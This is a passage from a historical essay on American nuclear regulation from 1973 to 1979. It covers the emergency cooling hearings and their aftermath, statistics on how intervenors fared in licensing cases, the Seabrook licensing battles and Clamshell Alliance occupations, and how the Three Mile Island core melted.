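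Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued in 1973 to stop twenty plants that the AEC had licensed under the interim limits. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants* (1973) describes the case. The trial court sent the plaintiffs back to the AEC, which refused to close the plants or reduce their power. "We do not live in a risk-less society," the commissioners wrote, adding that the law required only reasonable assurance of safety and that none of the experts Nader relied on supported such drastic action. Their argument was convincing against closure but weaker against power cuts, given Colmar's testimony. The appeals court nevertheless sided with the AEC in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975).

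In closing arguments at the national hearing, three of the four reactor manufacturers wanted the AEC to loosen the interim limits, while General Electric could accept them as they stood. Kendall and Ford argued that the AEC had no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors at all. On December 28, 1973, the commissioners essentially adopted the staff's proposal, which was slightly stricter than the interim limits. The final rule lowered the temperature limit by 100 degrees, to 2,200°F, and limited steam oxidation to 17 percent of the metal's thickness at any point. It kept the other interim limits, with changes in wording. Kendall had called the staff's changes largely "cosmetic" because they did not supply the missing experiments.

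But the rule applied to plants already in operation, which had six months to show that they complied. Cohen counts it as one of only two major backfits regulators had ordered by 1978. (The other concerned fire protection, after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.) Consolidated Edison closed its first Indian Point reactor because it did not want to pay for a new emergency cooling system.

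The hearings also changed the AEC. Its chairman, James Schlesinger, had been upset to learn how weak the evidence for the limits was after his staff had assured him it was sound. His successor, the marine biologist Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw in May 1973 and demanded his resignation a few weeks later. The trade press reported that safety researchers in Idaho were "dancing in the streets".

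In 1974 Congress voted to dissolve the AEC. Benson lists the agency's loss of credibility in the hearings among the reasons, and Wellock adds that even members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, long the AEC's protectors, had begun to talk of breaking it up. The White House also wanted to bring the government's energy programs together in one agency, and critics had complained since the 1950s that the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The hearings gave these critics sworn testimony that the office promoting reactors had suppressed its own laboratory's doubts about their safety. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

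Opponents also helped bring about a study that weakened both sides' arguments. In 1957 the AEC published an estimate that a very bad accident could kill 3,400 people. A 1965 update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths because newer reactors were larger, but the AEC withheld it. After Cherry threatened to sue for the update, the AEC's leaders decided they had to release it. By then they were counting on Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to show that such an accident was a one-in-a-million event. His August 1974 draft found that the likely harm was low, but it put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 17,000 a year for each reactor, or roughly one meltdown every 170 years in a country with 100 reactors.

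The Reactor Safety Study (1975) attributed most of the risk to small leaks, operators' mistakes and single faults that disabled several systems at once. Weaknesses of these kinds were behind the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The AEC and its critics had both concentrated on large pipe breaks during the hearings. The study had serious flaws, and the NRC partly withdrew its support for it in 1979.

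### How often intervenors won

The national hearing was unusual because most intervenors fought one plant at a time before a licensing board. Linda Cohen studied how they did, using a sample of 116 reactors whose owners applied for construction permits between 1966 and 1974. She left out second units with the same history as the first. She used the published decisions of the boards, appeal boards and commissioners to sort the objections into six types and record how each ended. She then used a regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors, to estimate how many months each type of objection added to the wait for a permit, compared with other applications from the same year.

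| Type of objection | Cases | Lost | Months added (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the environmental review | 25 | 21 | 6.4 (3.4) |
| Environmental harm, including cooling water | 22 | 14 | −2.2 (2.9) |
| Safety in normal operation | 24 | 20 | 0.5 (3.3) |
| Accidents | 18 | 18 | 11.2 (3.5) |
| Construction quality, evacuation and security | 14 | 14 | 7.1 (3.2) |
| Conduct of the hearing | 40 | 21 | −3.7 (2.9) |

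"Lost" here means that the board rejected the objection, ruled that it did not belong in the case, or deferred it to another stage or body. Excluding complaints about the conduct of the hearing, intervenors lost about 85 percent of their objections (87 of 103 by the table's own subtotals, 89 of 103 by Benson's sum of the separate entries). Most of the rest brought small concessions, such as extra monitoring or tests. Only four were major victories, all on environmental issues.

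One of those four came at Nine Mile Point 2 in New York. The Environmental Defense Fund argued that the AEC had to consider whether saving electricity would make the plant unnecessary. The licensing board refused, but the AEC overruled the board because it expected to lose in court otherwise. The board then heard the evidence but approved the plant, reasoning that it could replace older stations even if demand did not grow. Shortly afterward, the utility postponed construction by a year because demand had fallen.

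Intervenors lost every objection about accidents, because the boards ruled that these were challenges to general rules. Yet cases with such objections took about 11 months longer, with a likely range of roughly 4 to 18 months based on the standard error. Cohen attributes this to the regulators sharing the intervenors' doubts. The boards could have thrown these questions out at the start but allowed discussion of them, while the staff reviewed the plants more carefully. Legal maneuvering does not seem to explain the delay. Opponents complained about the conduct of the hearing in 94 percent of the cases where they were well funded, and such complaints had no measurable effect on the time taken.

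That argument is good but not conclusive. Intervenors may have raised accidents mainly at plants with obvious weaknesses, whose licensing would have taken longer anyway, and a case delayed for other reasons gave opponents more time to add objections. An opponent who wanted delay could also have caused it by raising a serious safety question, without legal tricks. Benson's later work on operating licenses found that greater participation by state governments was associated with a somewhat longer licensing process, about 9 percent for a typical difference in participation between cases, though he does not claim to have shown that one caused the other.

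Interventions could also delay plants that no private group opposed. One was the Tennessee Valley Authority's Hartsville plant, whose permit took 32 months. About three months of delay came from a halt to all licensing in 1976, which followed a court ruling that intervenors had won in another case. The Comptroller General, who audits federal agencies for Congress, partly blamed the NRC for about seven months of unnecessary delay. The agency took 33 days to place a short notice in the *Federal Register* and more than a year to set up and begin the hearing.

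### Vermont Yankee

That halt began on August 13, 1976, after the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the regulators in two cases. In one, the Natural Resources Defense Council's case over radioactive waste and the Vermont Yankee plant, the court found that the AEC's general proceeding was not thorough enough for so serious a subject. In the other, over the Midland reactors in Michigan, it held that the AEC should have looked further into saving electricity as an alternative.

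In April 1978 the Supreme Court reversed both rulings without dissent. Justice Rehnquist's opinion barred courts, in almost every case, from making agencies follow more procedures than Congress had required. At Midland the intervenors had mentioned conservation without developing the point, and Rehnquist wrote that they could not do that and then ask a court to overturn the license. "Time may prove wrong the decision to develop nuclear energy," he wrote, but Congress and the states had to make that judgment, not the courts.

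This left intervenors with one reliable kind of lawsuit. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings* (1982), a guide for prospective intervenors, Dean Hansell wrote that courts deferred to the NRC on technical matters and on the general promotion of nuclear power, and seemed willing to overrule it only when it had misread a law. Intervenors had won the Calvert Cliffs case in 1971 on that kind of claim.

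### Were the hearings a charade?

Opponents had good reasons to think so. Hansell wrote in 1982 that the NRC had still never denied a utility a license for a nuclear plant. Kendall concluded that the AEC had held the national hearing mainly to keep emergency cooling out of the local ones while it licensed plants in large numbers. Cherry accused the Midland board of prejudging the case. The *Affidavit of Myron M. Cherry* (1973) quotes one board member telling the intervenors that they had to convince the board the reactor was "improper". It also quotes the chairman, the law professor Arthur Murphy, as shuddering at the thought of a full environmental hearing. While the case was still open, Murphy had written an article arguing that the AEC could not do what the environmental act required. Cherry was the losing side's lawyer and picked the worst passages from a long transcript, but a fair judge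 would not have told the intervenors to prove the reactor improper, because the utility had to show that its plant was safe.

The absence of refusals is weaker evidence than it seems. The staff usually settled its doubts before a hearing by making the utility change the design, and utilities that expected a refusal tended to withdraw, as at Bodega Bay and Ravenswood. In New Jersey, Public Service Electric and Gas wanted to build a nuclear plant on Newbold Island in the Delaware River. After a contested review found too many people living nearby, the company moved the project farther down the river to Hope Creek. The move kept the plant away from that population without a refusal.

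Intervenors also made the staff more careful. Hansell, a former assistant attorney general of Illinois, wrote that reviewers worked more thoroughly when they expected opponents to cross-examine them. At Browns Ferry, persistent intervenors showed that the plant had only one room for its control cables, although the utility had claimed there were two. A fire that started in that room shut the plant down for months. In Oklahoma, intervenors drew attention to a permit that would have let the Black Fox plant release radioactive material three miles upstream of a Tulsa suburb's water intake. Hansell was writing for intervenors and had reason to choose flattering examples, but an AEC appeal board, which had no such reason, wrote in 1974 that intervenors had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues in license cases.

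Intervenors had their larger effects through general rules, which a count of wins and losses at individual plants misses. They lost every accident objection in Cohen's sample, but by raising the same complaints at enough plants, they helped force the national hearing and a rule that applied to every commercial light-water reactor in the country. Similarly, the Calvert Cliffs plant got its licenses, but the case led to a fuller review for every later applicant. These changes did little for people who lived near a particular site and wanted its reactor stopped.

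It had also cost Ford and Kendall about $200,000 by the time Primack and von Hippel wrote, and they had raised much of the money themselves. In the autumn of 1972, with the hearing unfinished and the AEC still licensing plants, they decided to take the hearing record to the public. *Science* magazine had run a series of articles on the dispute, and the *New York Times* and other large papers began to cover it regularly. Nader joined them in January 1973, and in May ABC broadcast an hour-long documentary on reactor safety. Ford and Kendall also testified before the California legislature during its debate over nuclear power.

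## Seabrook: hearings, lawsuits and occupations, 1969–1980

Opponents of nuclear power got their first big chance to put the question to voters in California in 1976, with Proposition 15, a ballot measure that would have restricted nuclear plants in the state. In February three engineers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned from General Electric's reactor business and joined the campaign for the measure. In June voters rejected it by about two to one, which gave opponents reason to doubt that the public would restrict nuclear power where licensing boards would not.

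Some Seabrook opponents were already looking to West Germany. In February 1975 local people occupied the construction site of a reactor at Wyhl, on the Rhine. According to NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, written by a former member of the American group that took Wyhl as its model, thousands of farmers held the site until the plant was cancelled. This account is simplified, since a German court also ordered construction to stop that March, but it was the version that reached New England.

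Opponents of the plant at Seabrook, a town of about 5,000 people on New Hampshire's short coast, used both hearings and occupations for years, which makes their campaign a good case for comparing what each could do.

### Clam larvae and cooling water

Residents formed the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League on March 29, 1969, after the Public Service Company of New Hampshire announced the Seabrook plant, according to the University of New Hampshire Library's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League Papers*. The company applied for permits to build two reactors in 1973. The League and a regional group, the New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution, opposed the plant in the licensing hearings. Robert Backus, who became the League's lawyer, recalls in the Clamshell Alliance's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League* that nearly all the state's larger law firms had refused to oppose the utility, some because they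 did not want the fight and others because they had partners on the board of one of the plant's owners.

Backus came to think that contesting a license before the NRC was like protesting gambling before the Las Vegas City Council. Anthony Roisman, the lawyer from the Calvert Cliffs case, gave him a reason to carry on. The Nixon administration wanted a thousand reactors by 2000, and Roisman reasoned that if the NRC licensed that many, it would have to turn down at least one to keep any credibility. Both men thought Seabrook was the obvious candidate. Utilities never built anything like a thousand reactors, so nobody found out whether Roisman was right.

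The League's best evidence concerned clams. The larvae of soft-shell clams float just offshore before the tide carries them into Hampton Harbor to settle, and a biologist working with the League testified that the plant's seawater intake could kill billions of them. Seabrook's two reactors would have had to get rid of 16 billion BTU of waste heat an hour, about 4,700 megawatts, or twice the electricity they would make. The company planned to do this with seawater, returning it to the Gulf of Maine 39°F warmer, roughly two to four times the usual rise. Operators would also occasionally send water at 120°F out through the intake tunnel to kill whatever was living there. Chief Judge Frank Coffin gives these heat and temperature figures in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1978).

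Cooling towers would have avoided most of this, but they might have cost more than $60 million, according to Time's July 1978 article *The Endless Seabrook Saga*. Federal water law counted heat as a pollutant, so the company needed a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as well as the NRC's approval. Its plan did not meet the EPA's standards, but the law allowed an exemption if the company could show that they were stricter than the local fish, shellfish and wildlife needed. Backus thought that an agency with "environmental" in its name would give the League a better chance than the NRC had.

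John McGlennon, who ran the EPA's New England office, approved the seawater system in June 1975 after an informal hearing. That October he required the company to move the intake from 3,000 to 7,000 feet offshore. The League asked for a full hearing, with evidence and a judge, and got one in March and April 1976. While McGlennon was still considering the record, a divided licensing board authorized the construction permits, and the company started work that summer. In November McGlennon reversed himself and refused the exemption. Backus says everyone was shocked, including him.

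The company now had permission to build the plant but could not legally run it. On January 6, 1977, its directors cut work at the site to the lowest practical level and expected to keep about 50 workers there, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1977). The NRC's appeal board also ordered a halt. Rowden, the NRC's chairman when the halt began, wrote that it lasted more than half a year and left the fate of about $200 million of the company's spending uncertain.

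The EPA then reversed its decision again. President Carter's new administrator, Douglas Costle, took up the company's appeal and had six of the agency's staff review the evidence. Three outside experts had just agreed with McGlennon, but the staff panel found that the company had proved its case on everything except the hot water in the intake tunnel. Costle asked the company for more information on that point, refused the League a hearing on it, and granted the exemption. Construction resumed in the summer of 1977.

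The League and the Audubon Society of New Hampshire sued, and in February 1978 Coffin's court ruled that Costle had acted illegally. Coffin wrote that such decisions had to rest on a formal record, because otherwise a court might never see the evidence that determined what happened to the estuary. Time reported that the judges also objected to Costle's refusal to let outsiders question the staff panel. The EPA had to hold hearings again, and the company kept building. At the end of June the NRC's commissioners voted two to one to stop work from July 21 until the EPA decided. By then the plant was about 15 percent complete, and some 2,200 laborers hurried to do as much as they could before the deadline.

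The second halt was short. The EPA approved the seawater system again about a month after the commissioners' vote. The League challenged that decision too, and lost (*Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1979).

### Building while the agencies decided

The company had a good reason to keep building, because the more it spent, the better Seabrook compared with other possible sites. The environmental act required the NRC to make that comparison. The commissioners told the licensing board to reject Seabrook only if another site was "obviously superior", and to count only the money the company had yet to spend. By July 1978 the company had spent $400 million on a $2.3 billion plant, so the comparison was between about $1.9 billion to finish at Seabrook and the full cost of starting again elsewhere.

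The New England Coalition challenged both rules, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld them in August 1978. Coffin's opinion in *New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978) defended the second rule as realistic, since finishing a half-built plant does cost less. But the judges were "troubled" that the rule "encourages the applicant to sink as much money into the proposed site as possible". They trusted the NRC to stop construction when necessary.

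The opponents had weakened their own case on alternative sites. They wanted the NRC to consider places in southern New England, some of which already had reactors, but nobody suggested this until the comment period had closed. At the hearing they called no witnesses to argue that any of those sites was better. Judge Levin Campbell recounts this in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979). The commissioners had ordered a review of the southern sites anyway, but they dropped it in June 1978, reasoning that 18 northern sites had already failed to beat Seabrook and three more were unlikely to. The court accepted that as well.

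The opponents' safety arguments fared no better. NRC rules required the nearest center of more than about 25,000 residents to be at least one and a third times as far from a reactor as the outer edge of the thinly populated zone around the plant. The licensing board treated Portsmouth, 12 miles away, as that center. The New England Coalition pointed out that up to 37,000 people might crowd the beach on a peak summer day, and the beach began 1.67 miles from the reactors. The appeal board agreed that the beach should count, even though the people on it were not strictly residents. This reduced the zone's permitted radius from 1.5 miles to 1.25. The plant had more safety margin than the rules demanded, so it met the smaller limit without any changes.

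Elizabeth "Dolly" Weinhold, from the neighboring town of Hampton, argued that a fault near the site meant the plant needed more protection against earthquakes. The appeal board ruled against her in July 1977, with one member, Michael Farrar, dissenting. Nearly two years later, when Farrar had still not issued his dissenting opinion, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused her request to suspend construction. Intervenors did win some small changes. For example, the NRC made the company reroute its power lines to protect a swamp, and the court upheld the condition, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Serv. Co. of N.H. v. NRC* (1978).

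### The Clamshell Alliance

In the spring of 1976 several coastal towns voted against the plant at their annual meetings. Seabrook itself voted against it by 768 to 632, according to The Harvard Crimson, but Governor Meldrim Thomson encouraged the company to build regardless. A few opponents had already taken direct action. In 1974 Sam Lovejoy, a member of a commune in Massachusetts, had knocked over a weather tower at the site of a proposed reactor, and in January 1976 Ron Rieck sat on top of a weather tower at Seabrook for 36 hours.

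The licensing board's decision of June 29 persuaded more people that they had nothing to gain by waiting. In July they formed the Clamshell Alliance, a coalition of New England groups that opposed all nuclear plants. It was named for the clam flats the League had been trying to protect. Some founders had experience of the hearings, including Renny Cushing of Hampton, who had repeatedly testified before the licensing board. Others came from the civil rights, antiwar, feminist and labor movements. Two organizers from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, taught them nonviolent civil disobedience.

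The Alliance planned to make each occupation ten times the size of the last. "If they arrest 20, we'll come back with 200," Guy Chichester, a carpenter and one of the founders, told a meeting that July. On August 1, 18 New Hampshire residents walked down the railroad tracks to the site, some carrying saplings to plant in the bulldozed marsh. They talked with the police for a long time, refused to leave, and went limp when the officers arrested them. About 500 supporters cheered them on, according to *Taking Direct Action*, the Alliance's own history. Three weeks later police arrested about 180 people from around New England.

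Recruiting 1,800 people took longer. The Alliance held no occupation in the autumn. It organized a fair to promote solar and wind energy, rented an office in Portsmouth, and announced the next occupation for April 30, 1977.

### The occupation of 1977

Nobody could join the occupation without training. Veterans of the August arrests, working in pairs of one man and one woman, led sessions of about five hours in which recruits discussed the principles and acted out confrontations. Each class of 15 to 20 people then became an affinity group, though the Alliance gives the usual size as 8 to 15. The group traveled, camped and, if necessary, went to jail together. It brought enough food and medical supplies for several days.

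Each group had a medic, someone who dealt with reporters, someone who watched for troublemakers, and someone who stayed off the site to arrange food, lawyers and messages to employers. A spokesperson, or "spoke", took the group's views to a council of all the groups, which made decisions during the occupation. Groups decided by consensus, a Quaker practice in which members keep talking until everyone's concerns have been heard and, as far as possible, answered. One of the council's first decisions on the site was to lay out the tents in streets so that medical vans could get through.

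The Clamshell Alliance's *Seabrook* describes how the Alliance also gave its plans to the police, the National Guard, the company and the public in advance, withholding only the campsites and exact routes. The organizers were open partly on principle, since they wanted to win over everyone, including the police. Openness also made it harder for Governor Thomson to portray them as dangerous. Two days before the occupation he called it a "thinly disguised act of terrorism", and the *Manchester Union Leader*, the state's largest newspaper, warned of violence. Alliance members went to see Thomson and asked for his evidence, but according to the Alliance, he offered none.

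About 2,000 people reached the site on April 30. Most came by road, some crossed the marsh, and lobstermen ferried in more than a hundred. Three hundred state troopers watched from behind a fence. Thomson had agreed with the company the day before to leave the protesters alone as long as they stayed out of the 40-acre compound where the buildings were, so they spent the night in the parking lot. The next day he flew in by helicopter and asked them to go. Police then arrested the 1,414 who stayed. (The Alliance says 1,415.)

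New Hampshire was not ready for the protesters, although Thomson had known for more than a week roughly how many to expect. Hundreds spent the night on school buses and National Guard trucks without food or water, and some waited 14 hours to see a judge. One judge set bail at $100 while another nearby set it at $250.

Many of the prisoners then refused to pay bail. They were repeating a tactic from the previous August, when New Hampshire residents had turned down release without bail until the out-of-state prisoners got the same terms. Housing and guarding 1,414 people in five armories and several county jails was expensive for the state, and Thomson appealed to corporations and unions across the country for help with the cost. About half the prisoners left early. The others held workshops and talent shows, one of which National Guardsmen judged, and more than a hundred supporters camped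 nearby to bring them food and messages. After 13 days the state released the last 500 or so without bail.

The arrests put Seabrook in the national news for two weeks, and the armories brought together hundreds of activists who would otherwise have gone home the next day. Groups that copied the Clamshell Alliance soon appeared around the country, including the Abalone Alliance in California. The Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* quotes the NRC's historian, Tom Wellock, as saying forty years later that the Alliance had "really nationalized consciousness about nuclear power".

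### The dispute over fences

The Alliance wanted 18,000 trained occupiers for June 24, 1978. By then the company had put up tall fences, so occupiers would need bolt cutters. Many members objected to cutting the fences because the Alliance had an informal rule against damaging property, which reassured the neighbors and gave police less reason to hit anyone. Supporters of cutting answered that protesters at Wyhl had stopped a reactor by occupying the site, which they could not have done from outside a fence. The planning committee proposed to let each group choose, but the members who opposed cutting did not want the two kinds of protest mixed.

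A few weeks before the date, New Hampshire's attorney general, Tom Rath, offered the Alliance the use of the site for a legal rally if everyone would leave afterward. The Alliance later learned that Rath had timed the offer with the group's divisions and slow decision-making in mind. It replied with a list of conditions, including an immediate end to construction, which the state took as a refusal. Meanwhile, some local people who had promised land for camping withdrew their offers. They feared violence from the police or the occupiers, and some had received threats of retaliation.

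Without the campsites, thousands of strangers would have had nowhere to gather. The coordinating committee decided it had no time to consult every local group and doubted they would agree anyway, so it accepted Rath's offer on its own authority. Up to 20,000 people came to the rally, including many local residents who would never have risked arrest. John Gofman, the former AEC scientist, attended, and Pete Seeger and Jackson Browne performed. A few days later, a sit-in outside the NRC's offices in Washington drew hundreds of people, though organizers had aimed for thousands.

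The rally drew the Alliance's largest crowd, but the organization never recovered from it. Members who wanted an occupation thought the committee had broken the consensus rule that held the Alliance together, and they formed a faction called Clams for Democracy. Consensus had worked well when everyone wanted the same thing, but in 1978 it gave members no way to settle a real disagreement and let the state choose when to force one.

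After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the dissidents proposed another occupation, which would include cutting the fence. When an Alliance congress did not approve it, they set up the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook. About 2,000 people came that October with wooden shields, bolt cutters and grappling hooks. They pulled down sections of fence, and police drove them off with tear gas, batons and fire hoses. They tried again the following May with about 1,500 people. A National Guard battalion and state police from five states kept them out, using guard dogs, Mace and hoses. Shipp's *New Hampshire thwarts occupation of nuclear site* reports at least 33 arrests and eight injuries by that Sunday.

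The authorities had also learned from 1977, when they let the protesters in, arrested them by the hundred and had to hold them for two weeks. In 1979 and 1980 they defended the fence and arrested few people, so the state had no crowded armories to pay for. The demonstrators' shields and grappling hooks also helped the state's case with the public. NH Radical History, whose author sided with nonviolence and worked for the Alliance at the time of the split, says the state came out of these clashes looking better than the demonstrators.

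### What stopped construction

The table sets the work in hearings and courts beside the protests.

| Date | Agencies and courts | Protests |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 1976 | EPA hearing on the seawater system | Coastal towns vote against the plant |
| June–August 1976 | Licensing board approves the plant; construction starts | Clamshell Alliance forms; 18 arrests, then 180 |
| November 1976 | EPA's regional office rejects the seawater system | |
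| January 1977 | Construction halts | |
| April–May 1977 | | Occupation; 1,414 arrests |
| Summer 1977 | EPA approves the system; construction resumes | |
| February 1978 | Court overturns the EPA's approval | |
| June 1978 | NRC orders a halt from July 21 | Legal rally of up to 20,000 |
| August 1978 | EPA approves the system again | |
| October 1979 | | Occupation fails |
| May 1980 | | Second attempt fails |

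The League's case before the EPA caused the first halt in construction, and the hearing in that case ended before the Clamshell Alliance existed. McGlennon ruled three months after the August arrests, but no participant's account suggests that they influenced him. When the 1977 occupiers came to stop construction and spent the night in the parking lot, the company had already nearly stopped work because of that ruling. A few weeks after their release, Costle approved the cooling system and work started again.

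The second halt came days after the rally, so the commissioners certainly knew the scale of public anger about Seabrook. But the League's court victory in February had reopened the EPA's decision, and a plant being built without a settled cooling system was a problem for the NRC whether or not people protested. Time concluded that neither the governor nor the protesters had influenced the stopping and starting of construction, and the dates mostly support this. Members of the Alliance disagreed about the order's significance. One spokesman told the magazine that it was the beginning of the end for nuclear power in the country. Another called it a "limited victory" because plants that the NRC delayed often resumed later, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Court Order Halts Seabrook Construction*.

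The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Clamshell Alliance campaigns against Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant, New Hampshire, 1976-1989* gives the campaign four points out of six for achieving its goals and lists a construction delay of more than a decade among its results. That is too generous for the period up to 1980, when the two construction halts, both won by lawyers, together lasted well under a year.

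The halts still cost the company money. The NRC estimated that a delay in starting construction cost an average utility more than $9 million a month. At that rate the first halt cost over $50 million, nearly as much as the cooling towers the company was trying to avoid. But neither halt could stop the plant permanently, because the League had won on clams and on the EPA's procedure, and the EPA could fix both problems by holding a better hearing and reaching the same answer.

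### Whether the two sides helped each other

The hearings gave the occupiers their symbol and their main grievance, that regulators had never refused a license. The occupiers invited people fighting the license to speak at their rallies. Backus remembers leaving a hearing in Manchester to find that members of the Clamshell Alliance had formed a human chain around the building. They gave the lawyers an ovation and then paraded through the city. In his account for the Alliance's website, he calls their support "unbelievable". He was unlikely to complain there, but he had no obvious reason to invent his gratitude.

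The occupations could have hurt the League by making all opponents look like extremists, and Thomson tried hard to make that happen. There is little sign that he persuaded the agencies or the judges, and the League won its most important lawsuit ten months after the mass arrests. The occupations mostly hurt the Alliance itself, which lost its campsites in 1978 when the neighbors became frightened.

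The occupiers also argued, and the lawyers could not refute, that every month of review let the company spend more on the plant, which made Seabrook harder to reject under the NRC's rules. Blocking construction was a sensible response, but it would have taken an occupation of months, as at Wyhl, and the Americans never held the site for more than a night or so.

Opponents also targeted the company's revenue. The Public Service Company was charging customers for construction work in progress, so they were paying for the plant years before it made any electricity. Jeff Brummer, one of the Alliance's founders, worked to make this the main issue in the 1978 election for governor. Hugh Gallen, a moderate Democrat who opposed the charges, beat Thomson that November and soon got a law passed against them. The Clamshell Alliance and the former member writing for NH Radical History both say that the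 issue largely decided the election. Both had reason to think so, and neither offers polling. But electric bills were easier to campaign on than the plant's effect on clam larvae, and the charges could annoy people who had no objection to nuclear power.

The law also undercut the NRC's finding that the company's finances were adequate to build the plant. The New England Coalition had argued in the hearings that the company could not afford it, since it would have to raise about twice its existing assets and had the lowest bond rating of any utility under the NRC's jurisdiction. The NRC disagreed, partly because it expected New Hampshire's utility regulators to approve favorable rates. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit accepted that reasoning in August 1978, and noted that the NRC could reconsider if circumstances changed. Three months later the voters elected Gallen. The company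 kept building on borrowed money and filed for bankruptcy in January 1988.

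## The Three Mile Island accident and public opinion, 1979

Less than five months after New Hampshire elected Gallen, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. The plant is on an island in the Susquehanna River, about ten miles from Harrisburg, the state capital. Metropolitan Edison, a local utility, ran its two reactors, and the newer one had been licensed to operate for just over a year. At four in the morning on March 28, 1979, that reactor began to lose its cooling water, and its operators did not realize it for more than two hours.

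### How the core melted

The reactor had two loops of water. The first ran through the core under such high pressure that it stayed liquid. Its heat boiled the water in the second loop, and the steam drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with water in the lower part and steam above, kept the first loop at the right pressure. A relief valve at the top of the tank opened if the pressure climbed too high.

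Workers were clearing a blockage in the equipment that purified the second loop's water when the pumps feeding that loop stopped. The turbine shut down, and the second loop no longer carried enough heat away. Pressure in the first loop rose, the relief valve opened, and the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Up to this point, about ten seconds in, the plant had responded as designed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it.

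A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, but it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. No instrument showed the valve's position or how much water covered the core. The operators judged the amount of water over the core from the water level in the pressurizer, which normally rises and falls with the amount of water in the whole loop. But the leak was at the top of the pressurizer, and steam forming elsewhere in the loop pushed water up toward it, so the gauge rose while the reactor was losing water.

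The emergency cooling system had started automatically about two minutes into the accident. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its steam cushion a surge in pressure could break the pipes. As the reading for its water level rose, they cut the emergency flow sharply. Later they switched off the main pumps, which were shaking because they were pumping steam along with the water. Nobody closed the second valve behind the stuck one until 6:22, and by then the top of the core was out of the water. The fuel rods overheated, their metal reacted with the steam to make hydrogen, and the fuel began to melt.

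It took years to find out how much of the core had melted. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, describes how engineers lowered a camera just over an inch wide into the core in 1982 and found a large hole above a heap of rubble. The utility was "encouraged" because shattered fuel had not necessarily melted. Strong evidence of melting came in February 1985, and by 1988 the estimate was that about half the core had melted. The first molten fuel to reach the bottom of the steel vessel had hardened in a little leftover water, forming a crust that shielded the steel from the rest. Researchers in a five-year international project concluded that the vessel was tougher than experts had believed, but they could not tell how close it had come to failing.

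### The accident the hearings had not debated

Kendall and Ford had questioned in 1972 whether emergency water could reach the fuel after a large pipe broke. At Three Mile Island the leak was small and the emergency pumps worked, but the operators turned them down. The temperature limits and computer models from the national hearing played no part in the accident.

Some people inside the industry had seen this accident coming. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where an operator noticed and closed the valve behind it. The same year Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority who also advised the NRC's safety committee, drafted a report explaining how the pressurizer level could mislead operators during a small leak. The NRC and Babcock and Wilcox, which designed both reactors, received drafts but did not find them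 urgent, and no warning reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

Intervenors were good at exposing disagreements that officials had kept quiet, as they had at the emergency cooling hearing, but only when someone already disagreed and the intervenors knew what to ask for. An intervenor with a subpoena could in principle have obtained Michelson's draft, but it's hard to see why one would have thought to look for it when both sides had spent years arguing about breaks in large pipes. The hearings also dealt mostly with equipment, because that was what the applications described, and operators' training was much harder to turn into a contested issue. The critics had been right that the regulators were too confident, but they had mostly worried about a different kind of accident.

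### Five days of alarm

Metropolitan Edison played down the accident on the first day, and on the second day an NRC inspector told reporters that the danger was over for people off the site. On Friday, March 30, a helicopter measured a high dose of radiation directly above one of the plant's stacks. Officials at NRC headquarters, who did not know where the helicopter had taken the reading, urged an evacuation. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, then discussed evacuation with Governor Richard Thornburgh without any reliable information from the plant, and compared the two of them to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions."

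Thornburgh compromised by advising pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. The advice applied to a few thousand people, but about 140,000 left.

On Saturday the alarm shifted to a hydrogen bubble at the top of the reactor vessel. Some NRC staff feared that radiation was splitting the water and adding oxygen to the bubble, which might then explode and break the vessel. Hendrie discussed the bubble and a possible evacuation at a press conference in the Washington area, while Harold Denton, the NRC official whom President Carter had sent to the site, assured reporters in Pennsylvania that there was no immediate danger. By Sunday afternoon, when Carter toured the plant, engineers had worked out that the bubble could not explode, because surplus hydrogen in the water would use up any free oxygen.

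State and federal officials also disagreed about whether to hand out potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. There was not enough of it near Harrisburg, so the federal government asked a chemical company for an emergency supply. The company called in workers at one in the morning and had the first 11,000 or so bottles ready by that evening. About 225,000 more arrived over the next five days. Joseph Califano, the federal health secretary, wanted the state to distribute the drug at once. The state's health officials refused because the measured doses were far below the level at which it was recommended, and because they thought distributing it might start a panic. The bottles went into storage in Arkansas.

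The officials arguing over evacuation did not know that the core had melted. Walker thinks that if they had known, they would have ordered a full evacuation without much debate. The containment building held anyway, so not knowing let them avoid the risks of moving the whole population.

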